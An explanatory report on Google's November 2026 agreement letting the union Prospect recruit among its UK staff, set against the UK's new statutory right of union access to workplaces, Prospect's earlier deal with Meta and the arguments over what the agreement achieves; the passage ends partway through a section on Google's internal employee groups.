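# Google's November 2026 agreement to let the union Prospect recruit among its UK staff

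## What Google and Prospect agreed

On 2 November 2026 Prospect, a British trade union for scientists, engineers and other specialists, announced an agreement with Google that allows it to speak to the company's UK staff and recruit them as members. Its officials may contact staff in person and online, and may use Google's offices, including the London headquarters at King's Cross, to hold sessions about joining a union. The agreement does not cover Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, where the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite the Union want Google to accept them as negotiators for the staff. Nor does it require Google to bargain with Prospect over pay or anything else.

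The announcement came on a Monday, three days after a new legal right of access took effect in Great Britain on 30 October. The right allows an independent union to ask an employer for physical and digital access to its workers, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *UK government confirms details of trade union right to access workplaces*. Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* linked the agreement to the new right, and a Google spokesperson said the company had made the agreement to comply with the new legislation.

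### The reported terms

Press reports of the terms rest mainly on Prospect's announcement and a short statement from Google. Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, quoted Prospect's description of the main term, which lets the union "connect with Google workers both physically and digitally". Physical access includes sessions in Google's offices, where Prospect will explain the benefits of membership. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, described the same arrangement and said Prospect aims to sign up enough members to seek formal recognition from Google and so gain a say over pay, flexible working and how the company introduces AI.

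Prospect already has its members' contact details, so the people it most needs to reach are those who have not joined. According to Telecompaper's *Google signs worker access agreement with UK union Prospect*, the new rights allow unions to communicate with non-union workers for the first time. That is somewhat overstated, since unions could always advertise online or hand out leaflets outside an office, but they had no general right to come inside. Such a right makes a considerable difference where staff work behind security gates and talk to one another on company systems.

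Kelly quoted Google's spokesperson calling the arrangement a "structured access agreement" for "Google UK's employees". "Structured" suggests that the two sides settled some rules about when and how Prospect may approach people. The word "employees" would ordinarily exclude the cleaners, security guards and others who work in Google's buildings for outside contractors.

The Guardian reported that the agreement covers staff at YouTube, which Google owns, but not those at DeepMind. Stan mentions neither point. Google's wording leaves both unclear, because "Google UK" could mean Google's whole British operation or one registered company, Google UK Limited, and the two may not have the same staff.

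Prospect had also signed an access agreement with Meta, the owner of Facebook, in September 2026, before the right of access took effect. Telecompaper's *Meta reaches voluntary access agreement with UK trade union* reported that it covers 5,000 UK employees and that Prospect already had members there. Meta also promised to tell its workers that they have the right to join a union, as Collins (2026) reported in *Meta gives Prospect Union access to UK employees ahead of new deadline*. This promise is useful to a union because a message from the employer reaches everyone, including people who would ignore an invitation from a union they had never heard of. Stan reports no similar promise from Google.

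### Who Prospect is

Prospect says it has more than 160,000 members, whom it describes as scientists, engineers, tech experts and other specialists. They work in fields including defence, energy, agriculture and telecoms, and the union's Bectu section represents people in media and entertainment. Prospect negotiates with more than 300 employers. It employs over 50 full-time negotiators, and more than 6,000 of its members are workplace representatives, some elected and some volunteers. It is not tied to a political party.

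In evidence to Parliament, Prospect described itself as an independent union with most of its members in the private sector, and reported significant advances in newer parts of the economy such as tech. "Independent" is a legal term meaning that no employer controls the union, which an official certificate confirms. Only independent unions can use the right of access, which rules out a staff association set up and funded by an employer.

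Even if 6,000 Google employees joined, which nobody expects, Prospect's membership would grow by less than 4%. The union would gain more from recognition at Google, where it does not yet negotiate.

### From membership to collective bargaining

"Letting a union in" can mean several things that British employment law treats separately but people unfamiliar with it often confuse.

Workers in the UK have a legal right to join a union, as Unite tells Google staff on a page written for them, and they do not need their employer's agreement. Members can get advice and legal support from the union, but an employer has no duty to negotiate with a union merely because some of its staff belong to it.

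Google and Prospect have so far reached an access agreement, which lets a union's officials meet or message an employer's workers, whether or not those workers are members. Its only effect is to make recruitment easier. If Google decided next month to change its bonus scheme, the agreement would not require it to consult Prospect first, even if many of the affected staff had come to a session at King's Cross.

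That would change with recognition, which is an employer's acceptance of a union as the body that bargains for a group of workers. Unite describes it as a legal status for a union that can show majority support, gained either through the employer's voluntary agreement or, if the employer resists, through a statutory procedure. The Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), a public body that decides disputes over union access and recognition in Great Britain, handles the statutory procedure.

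Recognition leads to collective bargaining, in which the union and the employer negotiate terms for a whole group of workers. According to Unite, a recognised union can negotiate pay rates, working hours and holidays. The company also consults it on health and safety, redundancies and the transfer of staff to a new employer when part of a business changes hands. The negotiated terms apply to everyone in the group, including workers who haven't joined the union.

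The group of workers a union bargains for is called the bargaining unit, and it can be a very small part of a company. In May 2025 the CWU applied to the CAC for recognition by Apple's British retail company, proposing a unit of the permanent staff, excluding managers, at a single shop in Cambridge, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2025). On 12 November 2026 the CWU and Unite applied for a much larger unit at DeepMind. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a report in WIRED, puts it at roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles and says they would "qualify for union membership" if the effort succeeds. This confuses membership with recognition, since DeepMind's staff can already join a union. The application would decide whether the two unions may bargain for them.

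An access agreement does not need a bargaining unit, so Prospect will have to propose one only if it asks for recognition. It could then choose all of Google's UK staff or a narrower group, such as one office or one type of job. Unite and the CWU have already campaigned jointly for recognition across Google's UK workforce, citing the mass layoffs of 2023 and repeated reorganisations among their reasons, as Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* sets out. By November 2025 they had applied to the CAC in a case concerning Google UK Limited, which is listed in *CAC Outcome* (2025).

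### How many people the agreement covers

Stan reported that Google has more than 7,000 staff in the UK. This figure probably includes DeepMind's staff, and it is not a count of the people Prospect may now approach.

Reuters reported in May 2026 that Google's entire UK workforce, including DeepMind, was about 7,000 people. City AM's *Google UK cuts 400 jobs as turnover nears £3bn* reported a similar total from the accounts of Google UK Limited, with headcount falling from 7,422 to 7,029 in 2024. UKTN's *Hundreds of jobs cut at Google UK, accounts reveal* (2025) specified that these figures are averages for the year. The 2024 average closely fits "more than 7,000" and may well be its source.

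That company's headcount of 7,029 may or may not include DeepMind's staff. DeepMind has its own registered company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, which published a separate *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, but that alone does not show which company employs the laboratory's staff. The Reuters report, which counts DeepMind within Google's UK total, is the better evidence.

The next step is to subtract DeepMind, and here the estimates differ a little:

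- In May 2026 the union itself referred to "over 1,000 workers" at DeepMind's London offices, in the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*.
- Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000, but for the product-focused roles in the proposed bargaining unit. DeepMind may have other UK staff outside it.
- Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, gives 1,200, both for the London office and for the group the unions would represent.

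Subtracting DeepMind's estimated 1,000 to 1,200 UK staff from 7,000 leaves 5,800 to 6,000 people covered by the agreement. If the 7,000 excludes DeepMind, the agreement covers a little over 7,000. The lower range seems more likely, because the only report that addresses the question directly counts DeepMind within the total. The true number would be lower still if DeepMind employs people in the UK whom none of these estimates count.

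The filings also give an average headcount for 2024, which does not reflect hiring and job cuts since then. Google UK's accounts for 2025 were due on 30 September 2026, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for GOOGLE UK LIMITED (03977902)*, so a more recent headcount may exist.

The uncertainty in the headcount is about a sixth of the workforce. It would matter most if Prospect later sought recognition for everyone the agreement covers, because its support would then depend on what share of them were members. Six hundred members would be 10% of 6,000 people but under 9% of 7,000.

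### What the two sides have not disclosed

The press coverage does not include the text of the agreement, and several of the missing terms would affect how much contact Prospect has with Google's staff in practice:

- **Duration.** An agreement that lasts for several years would give Prospect time to build up members slowly. A short one would put pressure on it to recruit quickly or negotiate again.
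- **Visits.** The reports do not give the number of sessions Prospect may hold, their length, or whether staff may attend during paid hours. They name King's Cross, but not the full list of offices.
- **Digital contact.** "Digitally" could mean that Prospect may email every employee directly. It could also mean that Google forwards an occasional message, or that staff can join a video call if they already know about it. Privacy matters too, since some people will hesitate to attend a session if their manager can see who signed up.
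- **Existing membership.** Reports give no figure for the members Prospect already has at Google, so there is no baseline against which to measure its recruitment.

The legal status of the agreement is also unclear. It could be a statutory access agreement, made under the new right and notified to the CAC, or a private arrangement. Google's remark about complying with the legislation suggests the first, but an employer might also sign a private agreement so that no union needs to make a formal request. The timing doesn't help much, because the right had existed for only three days, two of them a weekend, and Google and Prospect had presumably been talking before it took effect. Meta's agreement, which Telecompaper described as voluntary, shows that Prospect was willing to sign without waiting for the law.

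The distinction would matter most if Google stopped letting Prospect's officials in. Under a statutory agreement, Prospect could rely on the new law's penalties for employers that breach access agreements. Hogan Lovells describes these penalties as significant, and Stan puts the maximum fine for an employer that keeps refusing access at £500,000. If the agreement is private, Prospect would probably have to start again with a formal request under the new right.

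## How the legal right of access works

Before 30 October 2026, union officials could enter a British workplace only if the employer agreed or the CAC ordered access ahead of a ballot on recognition, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. Otherwise, a union had to work through any members it already had there. The Department for Business and Trade pointed out in its *Trade Union Statutory Access to Workplaces Final Impact Assessment* (2026) that this gave unions little scope to act where they had few or no members.

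An order from the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) could not help a union starting without any support, because a ballot comes late in the recognition process, after the union has built up some support. Even at that stage, the union and the employer could argue for weeks. In a case at Apple's British retail company, the union told the CAC on 3 November 2025 that Apple was refusing to meet the standards in the code of practice on ballots. The CAC's *Access decision* shows that the panel's chair was still looking for a way to settle the matter on 28 November.

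### The Act, the regulations and the Access Code

The new right comes from section 59 of the *Employment Rights Act 2025*, which also eased the rules on union recognition. Section 59 defines an access agreement, sets out how a union can get one and gives the CAC its powers. It leaves most of the figures, such as the number of days an employer has to reply and the size of the fines, to regulations.

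Ministers laid the main regulations before Parliament on 6 July 2026. A member of the House of Lords tabled a motion objecting to them but withdrew it on 14 October, the day both Houses approved the regulations. Ministers signed them the next day, and they took effect on 30 October, according to UK Parliament's *Trade Unions (Right to Access Workplaces) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026).

A statutory Code of Practice, the Access Code, covers practical details such as where meetings take place, how an employer passes on a union's emails and whether staff lose pay for attending. Global Workplace Insider's *Trade unions right of access to workplaces* (2026) explains that the Code creates no legal duties of its own, but the CAC must take it into account where relevant. An employer therefore does not break the law merely by ignoring the Code, though it will probably need a good reason if the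 dispute reaches the CAC.

### Making a request

Any union with a certificate of independence can request access, alone or with other unions. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs writes in *Employment Rights Act (ERA) 2025* (2026) that, under the Code, a union should first try to agree access informally and use the statutory procedure only if that fails.

The union must want access for one of the purposes listed in the Act: to meet, support, represent, recruit or organise workers, whether or not they belong to a union, or to facilitate collective bargaining. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *New rights for trade unions to access workplaces*, says this could include introductory meetings, presentations about membership and drop-in sessions for people who want help with a problem at work.

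The Act excludes organising industrial action, such as a strike, from these purposes. Prospect could not use a statutory right to enter Google's offices for planning a walkout, and Google could decline to forward an email meant to organise one. The exclusion does not affect any right to organise industrial action by other means.

According to the law firm Hill Dickinson, in *New trade union workplace access rights from October 2026* (2026), a union requesting access must describe the workers it wants to reach and say whether it wants physical access, digital access or both. It must also propose how often access will happen and how much notice it will give, list any facilities it needs, such as a private room, and name the official responsible. One request can cover several workplaces if the union explains why it has grouped them, so a union would not need a separate request for each Google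 office.

The request must also state that it is a statutory one, as the law firm Forsters notes in *The new trade union access right*. An informal email asking to visit does not start the timetable. Once a formal request arrives, the timetable runs even if the request goes to a general inbox and nobody senior reads it for a week. The employer cannot reject a request because of small clerical errors.

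### The timetable

The employer has 15 working days to reply. If it does not accept the request in full, the two sides have another 25 working days to negotiate. If they still disagree, either side has until 55 working days after the original request to ask the CAC to decide. Working days exclude weekends, Christmas Day, Good Friday and bank holidays.

A request made on Friday 30 October 2026, the first day of the new right, would have these deadlines if each side used all its time:

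| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Employer replies | 15 working days after the request | 20 November 2026 |
| Negotiations end | 25 working days after the reply | 29 December 2026 |
| Either side applies to the CAC | 55 working days after the request | 20 January 2027 |

These dates use the bank holidays of England and Wales and start each period on the working day after the request or reply, as the law firm CMS does in *Trade union access rights*. But the Act describes each period as "beginning with the day" of the request or reply, so a cautious employer would answer by 19 November.

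The deadline for applying to the CAC runs from the union's request, so the last stage, often described as a 15-day window, lasts 15 days only if the employer takes the full 15 days to reply. If the employer refused on Monday 2 November, negotiations would end earlier, on 7 December, but the union would still have until 20 January to apply.

If an employer doesn't reply to a request, the union can apply to the CAC as soon as the 15 working days are over, without waiting for a negotiation period. In the example, it could apply from Monday 23 November. Under the Act, only the union can apply in this situation, whereas either side can apply after failed negotiations.

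The parties can agree to negotiate for longer. If it was not reasonably practicable to apply in time, the CAC can extend the limit for applications to 70 working days, which in the example would be 10 February 2027. Section 59 sets no deadline for the CAC's decision. A union facing an employer determined to resist could therefore wait well over three months before its first visit.

### How the CAC decides

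The Act contains five "access principles", and the CAC's decision must be consistent with them:

- Union officials should be able to visit a workplace or contact its workers in any way that does not disrupt the business unreasonably.
- The employer should do what it reasonably can to make access possible.
- The availability of digital access is not enough reason to refuse physical access.
- The availability of physical access is not enough reason to refuse digital access.
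- The CAC should refuse access entirely only where that is reasonable in all the circumstances.

The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Trade union access rights new reforms confirmed* (2026), describes this as a presumption in favour of access, which seems a fair reading. An employer can argue about the day, the room or the number of visits with some hope of success, but it needs an unusual reason to keep the union out altogether. The rule on digital access also rules out offering the union only an intranet page, a compromise that might have been popular among office employers.

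The union does not have to show that any of the workers are members or want it there. According to Lewis Silkin, the CAC cannot consider the level of membership. Squire Patton Boggs found nothing in the Code that would let an employer refuse because most of its workforce said the visits were unwelcome. The rationale is that unions need access to find members, so a membership test would shut them out of the workplaces where the right matters most. The Act lets ministers make membership relevant through regulations, so a future government could add such a test without a new statute.

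The CAC must refuse access if the employer has fewer than 21 workers, including those of associated companies. The Department for Business and Trade estimated that around 90% of employers in Great Britain are below this size, but that they have only around 20% of the workers. It rejected a threshold of 250, which would have excluded around 42% of the workforce. Google is far above both thresholds.

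The CAC must also refuse access that would be contrary to national security or likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. Lewis Silkin doubts that this completely exempts employers that do sensitive work, since they could still allow digital contact or meetings in rooms that visitors already use. Under the Code, health and safety can also justify a refusal, but only in exceptional circumstances, and the employer and union should first try to reduce the risk.

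The CAC can also choose to refuse a request that would take excessive resources, such as new buildings or IT systems. It has the same choice if another union already has recognition or a statutory access agreement for some of the same workers, a rule that matters for the unions at DeepMind.

### The model terms

The regulations include model terms that the CAC must accept as reasonable. A union that asks for these terms and no more has a much better chance of getting them. Lewis Silkin lists five:

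- The union may have access, physical or digital, up to once a week.
- It must give five working days' notice of the first occasion and two working days' notice of each later one.
- The employer must make existing meeting spaces and communication channels available, as far as is reasonable.
- The employer must protect the privacy of direct communication between workers and the union, as far as reasonably possible.
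- Visiting officials must follow the employer's reasonable instructions, for example on identification or safety briefings.

Requests on model terms can also go through a shorter process. The CAC normally decides with a panel of three: a chair, a member with experience of representing employers and one with experience of representing workers. The CAC's chairman can give a less complex case to one person, and must consider whether the union has asked for model terms when judging the case's complexity.

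Employers have complained most about weekly access. In many workplaces, unions may seldom visit that often. Prospect already bargains with far more employers than it has full-time negotiators, so it could not send one to every new workplace each week. However, Lewis Silkin notes that a union's representatives among the employer's own staff count as officials for this purpose. If Prospect finds a few active members at Google, they could run many of the sessions.

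Neither the model terms nor the Code fixes the length of a visit. This is odd, because the separate rules for recognition ballots do set a length, which rose on 30 October to 45 minutes every five working days. Unions may well use that figure as a starting point. The government plans to review the access framework within its first six months and to consult in early spring 2027, according to the law firm Withers in *The UK Government responds to consultation on trade union access rights* (2026). It could settle the question then.

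### Access in practice

Under the Code, physical access should normally take place where people work, such as in a meeting room or an area next to their desks. If the employer normally uses the canteen for large staff meetings, the union should be able to use it too. Meetings should take place during normal working hours but, where possible, in breaks or towards the end of a shift. The Code also encourages unions and employers to fit access around events that many staff attend, such as inductions. Access to inductions would be valuable to a union at a company that hires steadily, because the union would meet new staff before they had formed a view of it.

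Managers should stay away from these meetings unless the union invites them, and they cannot question workers afterwards about what was said. Hill Dickinson says employers should also stop CCTV systems from recording the meetings. Union officials have to comply with reasonable rules on security and confidentiality. Lewis Silkin thinks it is unclear whether an employer that normally asks visitors to sign a non-disclosure agreement could make officials sign one. This could easily come up at a technology company.

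"Digital access" usually means that the employer passes on the union's material through its own systems, such as in an email, an intranet article or a post on the company's messaging service. The employer should send the material separately, not as part of a longer staff update, and copy the union into any email so that the union knows it was sent. The employer may also have to host an online meeting where the union gives a presentation and answers questions.

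Nothing in the Act requires or authorises an employer to disclose personal data without the person's consent, so a union can write directly only to workers who have agreed to share their contact details. Under a statutory agreement, Prospect could have Google send a message to everyone the agreement covers, but could not itself write to people who had not agreed to hear from it.

An email the employer forwards for the union does not count towards the union's weekly access unless the union wants it to. Lewis Silkin and Squire Patton Boggs worry that unions will ask employers to send large numbers of messages. An employer can refuse to forward a message only if sending it would breach a statutory obligation or if the message falls outside the agreed purposes. Email may be the most useful part of the new right for a union with few organisers, because emailing several thousand people takes no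 more effort than emailing fifty.

Law firms have disagreed about whether workers should be paid while they attend a union meeting. Squire Patton Boggs wrote in July 2026 that the Code did not cover this. In November, Hill Dickinson quoted a passage from the Code under which workers who attend during work time "should be paid, in full", and Lewis Silkin reads the Code in the same way. The quoted passage shows that the Code does cover pay. But Hill Dickinson also calls this pay an entitlement, which seems too strong for guidance that creates no duties of its own. A union that wants certainty would do better to write full pay into the access agreement, where the CAC can enforce it.

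### What happens when an employer refuses

An employer does not risk a fine by rejecting a union's request for access. Fines under the new right, the largest of which is £500,000, are for breaching an access agreement, and at that stage none exists. The union can then ask the CAC for access. If the CAC grants it, the law treats the CAC's terms as an access agreement between the two sides, and the employer can be fined for breaching them.

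Even a breach does not lead straight to a fine. The Act sets out the following steps:

1. One side complains to the CAC within three months of the alleged breach.
2. If the CAC upholds the complaint, it can declare that a breach took place, order steps to put it right and change the terms of the agreement. It cannot impose a fine at this stage.
3. If the same party breaches the agreement again within 12 months of that declaration, or disobeys the CAC's order, the other side can complain again.
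4. If the CAC upholds the new complaint, it can impose a fine of up to £75,000.
5. The cap rises to £150,000 for the next fine and to £500,000 for each one after that under the same agreement.

Hill Dickinson says the £75,000 cap applies to "a first breach", which leaves out the earlier declaration. The Department for Business and Trade is more precise, saying that the CAC may impose a penalty "in cases of repeated non-compliance". An employer that refused a request would ordinarily have to lose the case for access and then four separate complaints before it faced the £500,000 cap.

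It could reach that point sooner if it had several offices, because breaches at different workplaces count together when one agreement covers them all. Squire Patton Boggs notes that the CAC may also count breaches together if they happen before it rules on the first complaint.

The CAC can set a penalty below the cap. It considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, why it happened, how many workers it affected and how large the organisation is. According to *Employment Rights Act preparing for change*, by the law firm DLA Piper, the Code distinguishes deliberate or serious non-compliance from lower-level breaches. An employer whose receptionist turns a union official away by mistake should therefore pay far less than the maximum.

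Even the full £500,000 is small for a very large company. It is less than 0.02% of Google UK Limited's annual turnover, which City AM reported was close to £3 billion. The Act allowed ministers to tie the caps to a company's worldwide turnover, which would have threatened Google far more, but they chose fixed amounts. Publicity may be a stronger deterrent, since the CAC can also name employers that break their agreements.

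The fines go to the government, so a union gains no money from a successful complaint. Unions can also be fined if they repeatedly break the terms of their access. The CAC can hear complaints against outsiders who block access, such as a landlord who controls the building. Either side can appeal to the Employment Appeal Tribunal on a point of law, and a party that is fined can ask the tribunal to reduce or cancel the fine.

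### Private and statutory agreements

The CAC cannot enforce a private access agreement. Under the Act, a negotiated agreement is statutory only if the union made a formal request, the employer gave a formal reply, the two sides agreed terms in writing and they jointly notified the CAC. If they skip any of these steps, the agreement is private, though it may still work in practice.

Hill Dickinson warns that some employers may assume that a statutory agreement they reached willingly is binding "in honour only", when the CAC will enforce it just like one it imposed. Unlike an ordinary contract, a statutory agreement can be enforced only by complaining to the CAC, so a union cannot sue the employer for damages.

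An employer might prefer a private agreement because it carries no risk of a fine. Partly for this reason, Lewis Silkin recommends voluntary arrangements to companies that already recognise a union. A union might accept a private agreement because it is quick and flexible. The two sides can change it whenever they like, and it can last longer than the two years the CAC allows. A statutory agreement can also change or end early, but only if both sides agree in writing and notify the CAC.

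The union's main risk with a private agreement is delay. If Google stopped co-operating and Prospect had to make a formal request, Google could take 15 working days to reply and then let the negotiation period run out without agreeing. Prospect could not apply to the CAC until 40 working days, or about two months, after its request. Under a statutory agreement, Prospect could complain at once.

Google and Prospect had just enough time to make a statutory agreement by Monday 2 November. The time limits are maximums, so they could have settled the terms in advance, exchanged the formal request and reply on Friday 30 October, and notified the CAC by Monday. Any agreement they signed before that Friday would have been private, at least at first, because unions could not yet make statutory requests.

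Google's staff may soon be able to find out whether the agreement with Prospect is statutory. *Statement of Trade Union rights* (McDonald, 2026) explains that from 1 January 2027 employers must give workers a written statement of their right to join a union, which must identify any statutory access agreement. If Google's statement lists an access agreement with Prospect, the CAC can enforce that agreement.

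## The case that the agreement is a breakthrough

Prospect called its agreement with Google a "landmark". Its general secretary, Mike Clancy, called it "a powerful signal of intent" and said the union could negotiate agreements "with even the biggest global tech companies", as Stan reported. Clancy also described the agreement as part of wider momentum for unions in the UK's technology industry.

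The claim has some force because unions have made little progress at technology companies before. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) describes Silicon Valley's white-collar workers as largely detached from organised labour. Some groups connected with Google had won union contracts, but these groups could be tiny. Fortune's *Google contract staff reach union deal banning keystroke monitoring* (2024) reports that a December 2024 contract between the Alphabet Workers Union and the consultancy Accenture covered about 25 people who worked on Google Help. It gave them protections on remote work and surveillance, far more than Prospect has won for anyone at Google. But Accenture employed those workers, whereas Prospect can now try to recruit thousands of people whom Google employs directly.

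Prospect's stated aim is to recruit enough of Google's UK staff to seek recognition. The government designed the right of access with the same sequence in mind. While the Employment Rights Act was still a bill, CMS described the purpose as giving unions without recognition a chance to recruit and organise "in order to gain recognition". The agreement's failure to give Prospect bargaining power is therefore a weak criticism, since neither the union nor the government expected that to come first.

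Supporters can also point to how poor the alternatives were. Unions without access could leaflet outside or, as Lewis Silkin's *New TUC proposals* recounts, hold information sessions at nearby venues. Either way, employees had to make an effort to hear about a union they might never have considered joining. A session in a Google meeting room is much easier to attend. It may also reassure people who worry that joining a union would damage their careers, because the company has agreed to host it.

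### The Meta agreement

Clancy's claim would be weaker if Google were the only example, but Prospect had signed a similar agreement with Meta six weeks earlier.

Prospect had members at Meta for years before that. In Prospect's *Meta job cuts deeply worrying for workers and UK tech sector* (2023), Clancy promised to support them through a round of redundancies. In January 2025, Meta announced another round, planning to cut about 5% of its global workforce. In Prospect's *Further job cuts at Meta concerning for workers and UK tech sector* (2025), Rachel Curley, its deputy general secretary, said the union would contact the company as soon as possible to make sure that "a proper consultation takes place". Within days, the union also wrote to Meta about the company's decisions to end fact-checking and diversity programmes.

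HR Grapevine's *UK Meta staff concerned over firm's DEI & job cuts* (2025), which reported the letter, said that Prospect "represents Meta's UK workforce". Meta had not recognised the union, so Prospect represented only its own members there.

The two sides began talking in 2026, and news of an agreement came on 21 September. Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union strikes deal with Meta to open up access*, reported that the agreement lets Prospect speak to some 5,000 UK staff about its work and the benefits of membership, and recruit those who are interested. It was the union's first formal agreement with Meta. A Meta spokesperson said employees who wanted to know more about joining now had "a straightforward way to do so".

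Meta signed 39 days before the right of access took effect and more than three weeks before Parliament approved the regulations that made the right usable. At that point, neither Prospect nor the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) could have forced Meta to give the union access. This makes Meta's agreement the best evidence for Clancy's view that large technology companies will negotiate, although Meta knew the law was coming.

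The early date also has a disadvantage for the union, because the agreement had to be a private one, at least at first.

Meta promised to tell its workers that they have the right to join a union. It may have done so a few months sooner than it had to, and perhaps more noticeably, but Google's staff should get the same basic information in the written statement that becomes compulsory in January 2027.

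### How the two agreements compare

| | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Date of announcement | 21 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| Timing | 39 days before the right of access took effect | Three days after |
| UK staff covered | About 5,000 | Probably 5,800 to 6,000 |
| Staff left out | None reported | Google DeepMind |
| Form of access | Prospect may speak directly to staff; reports do not specify where | In person, including in offices, and online |
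| Promise to tell staff of their right to join | Yes | None reported |
| Company's explanation | Gives interested employees a simple way to learn about membership | Complies with new workplace legislation |
| Existing Prospect members | Some, number unpublished | Number unpublished |
| Recognition | No | No |

Meta's agreement looks better for Prospect on most of these points. Collins reported that it applies to all of Meta's UK employees, so the union does not have to work out who is included before inviting them. Meta's explanation is also warmer. Its spokesperson talked about what employees might want, while Google's spoke of meeting "new requirements".

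Both companies compared the agreement with their existing work with groups that represent employees, and Meta said it was approaching Prospect "in the same way". A union might welcome the comparison as a sign that the company does not see it as a threat. But it could also mean that the company expects to listen to Prospect without ever bargaining with it.

Google's agreement may have two advantages over Meta's. The reports specifically mention online contact and sessions at King's Cross, and the agreement may be statutory and therefore enforceable. It also matters because it came second. One agreement might have reflected something peculiar to Meta, such as a manager used to dealing with unions. Prospect can now tell the next company that its competitors have already agreed.

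### Other technology employers

No other large technology company appears to have announced or publicly refused a UK access agreement between September and early December 2026. Stan mentions only Meta as a precedent for the Google deal. So "even the biggest global tech companies" currently refers to two companies, both of which signed with the same union.

It is too early to read much into the lack of other access agreements. Employers do not have to publicise them, and usually only the employer and the union would know about a refusal at first. Under the statutory timetable, a dispute over even the earliest formal request might not reach the Central Arbitration Committee until January.

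More access requests will probably follow. The CWU, which has a branch for technology workers, held a national briefing on access shortly before the right took effect. It has appointed an interim access coordinator and set up a central address where branches can send information on "target companies", according to a letter in CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU’S APPROACH TO NEW ACCESS RIGHTS* (2026). The letter does not name the companies.

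Some of them may be much less accommodating than Meta. Gary Smith, general secretary of the GMB, a large general union, predicted in March that anti-union businesses "with deep pockets" would push back hard against access. Smith (2026), in *COMMENT*, gave Amazon as the example and accused it of "union-busting" during the GMB's long campaign at its Coventry site. He said the new right could be a "gamechanger" but was not guaranteed to be, because weak rules would be easy to get around.

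Amazon has also opposed unions elsewhere. ABC News' *Amazon vows to fight the company's first North American union contract* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Amazon vowed to fight a contract covering hundreds of workers at a warehouse in British Columbia, its first site in North America with a collective agreement. That dispute is about bargaining under Canadian law, so it does not predict how Amazon would answer a request for access in Britain, but it is a reason to doubt that Clancy's claim holds for every large technology company. The claim may be less likely to hold for Amazon's warehouses, because a union there could seek changes to the pace and organisation of the work that the whole business depends on.

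### The Trades Union Congress's case for access

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation that most large British unions belong to, argues more broadly that access is good for employers as well as workers. Its general secretary, Paul Nowak, made this case in the TUC's *Union access means better workplaces* (2026) on the day the right took effect.

On this account, workers can find out about unions without facing "unnecessary and unfair barriers". Nowak recalls being stuck outside workplaces as an organiser. Workers who go on to organise can expect more training, quicker solutions to problems and a stronger sense that their employer values them. Nowak has also claimed that unionised workplaces offer better pay and safer jobs, the Morning Star reported. Employers are supposed to gain from lower staff turnover, better communication and an easier time managing change.

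Nowak first cites well-known companies that work with unions, including Airbus, Rolls-Royce and Tesco. These examples are good evidence against the fear that a union must hold a business back. They are much weaker evidence that unions help a business succeed, because Google and Meta have become far larger than any of the three with very little union involvement.

The claim that unions reduce turnover is similarly hard to establish. People may stay longer because a union has improved their jobs, but workplaces where people already tend to stay are also easier to organise. Either explanation would produce lower turnover in unionised workplaces, so comparing them with non-unionised ones can't tell us which is right.

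The CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff, told the government that many employers appreciate the "potential mutual gains" of working with recognised unions. This carries more weight than the same statement from a union, because CIPD members generally represent employers. But the CIPD also warned that a right of access could have far-reaching implications for how businesses operate and would take up their resources. Other business groups have called the rules disruptive and bureaucratic.

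Most of the benefits in the TUC's argument come from unions already established in a workplace, and often from collective bargaining. Nicola Smith of the TUC said in evidence to MPs, published by UK Parliament, that the new rights would let the economy benefit from "the gains that we know collective bargaining brings". In this argument, access is valuable mainly as a way to establish a union and bargain collectively. If Prospect visited King's Cross every week for two years and few people joined, Google would have little reason to expect lower turnover.

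It is also unclear how well the argument fits Google. The TUC's *Employment Rights Bill Committee stage briefing for committee members* (2024) said the legislation would matter most to people "trapped in low-paid and insecure employment", which does not describe most software engineers. The point about managing change seems more relevant to them, since a union could let them question the next reorganisation collectively.

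### Access and membership

One objection is that an access agreement does not itself add members, because Google's staff can ignore Prospect's invitations. Even if all 5,000 people joined, they would be too few to produce the "national surge in union membership" that Collins's headline suggested the Meta agreement could spark.

Membership figures would help settle how much the agreements have achieved, but Prospect does not appear to have published any for Meta, Google or technology companies as a group. Kelly gives the closest figure, roughly 50,000 members in science and technology, but that category is much broader than software and internet companies, and most of those members may work elsewhere.

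Unions have claimed membership growth without giving numbers. Clancy said in May 2023 that technology workers worried about job losses were "increasingly joining unions like ours". UNI Europa, a European federation of service unions, reported "accelerated growth" in union membership at Google in the UK, Ireland and Switzerland, and attributed it partly to layoffs. Both claims are plausible, because layoffs give people an immediate use for a union's advice. But growth from 20 members to 60 would also be fast, and would still leave a union far from recognition at a company of Google's size.

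Prospect may have good reasons to keep its figures private. Publishing a low number would show the employer that it had little to worry about, and could discourage people from joining. The lack of figures is therefore not evidence that recruitment has failed, but without them outsiders cannot yet confirm the momentum Clancy describes.

The better reply to the objection is that Prospect recruited at Meta when it had no right to enter the building, so it should do better now that it can. Together, the two agreements let it approach about 11,000 people. If one in ten joined, its science and technology membership would grow by 1,100, or about 2%. That would be a modest gain for the union as a whole, but it would give Prospect several hundred members at each company, some of whom might run meetings and recruit their colleagues.

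## The case that Google is complying with the law

Google described the agreement much less warmly than Prospect did. In the statement Kelly reported, a spokesperson said the company had signed to comply with new legislation while "preserving the respectful, direct dialogue our culture is built on". "Direct dialogue" normally means that managers and staff talk without a union in between. So Google presented the agreement as a legal requirement it could meet without changing how it deals with its staff.

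### Google's existing staff groups

Google also said the agreement builds on its work with "internal employee representative groups", but did not name them. Such groups usually consist of employees who pass on colleagues' concerns and hear about the company's plans. Some are permanent, while others exist for one purpose. For example, a British employer planning at least 20 redundancies at one site within 90 days must consult representatives of the affected staff. If the employer recognises no union, the staff can elect colleagues to represent them in that consultation.

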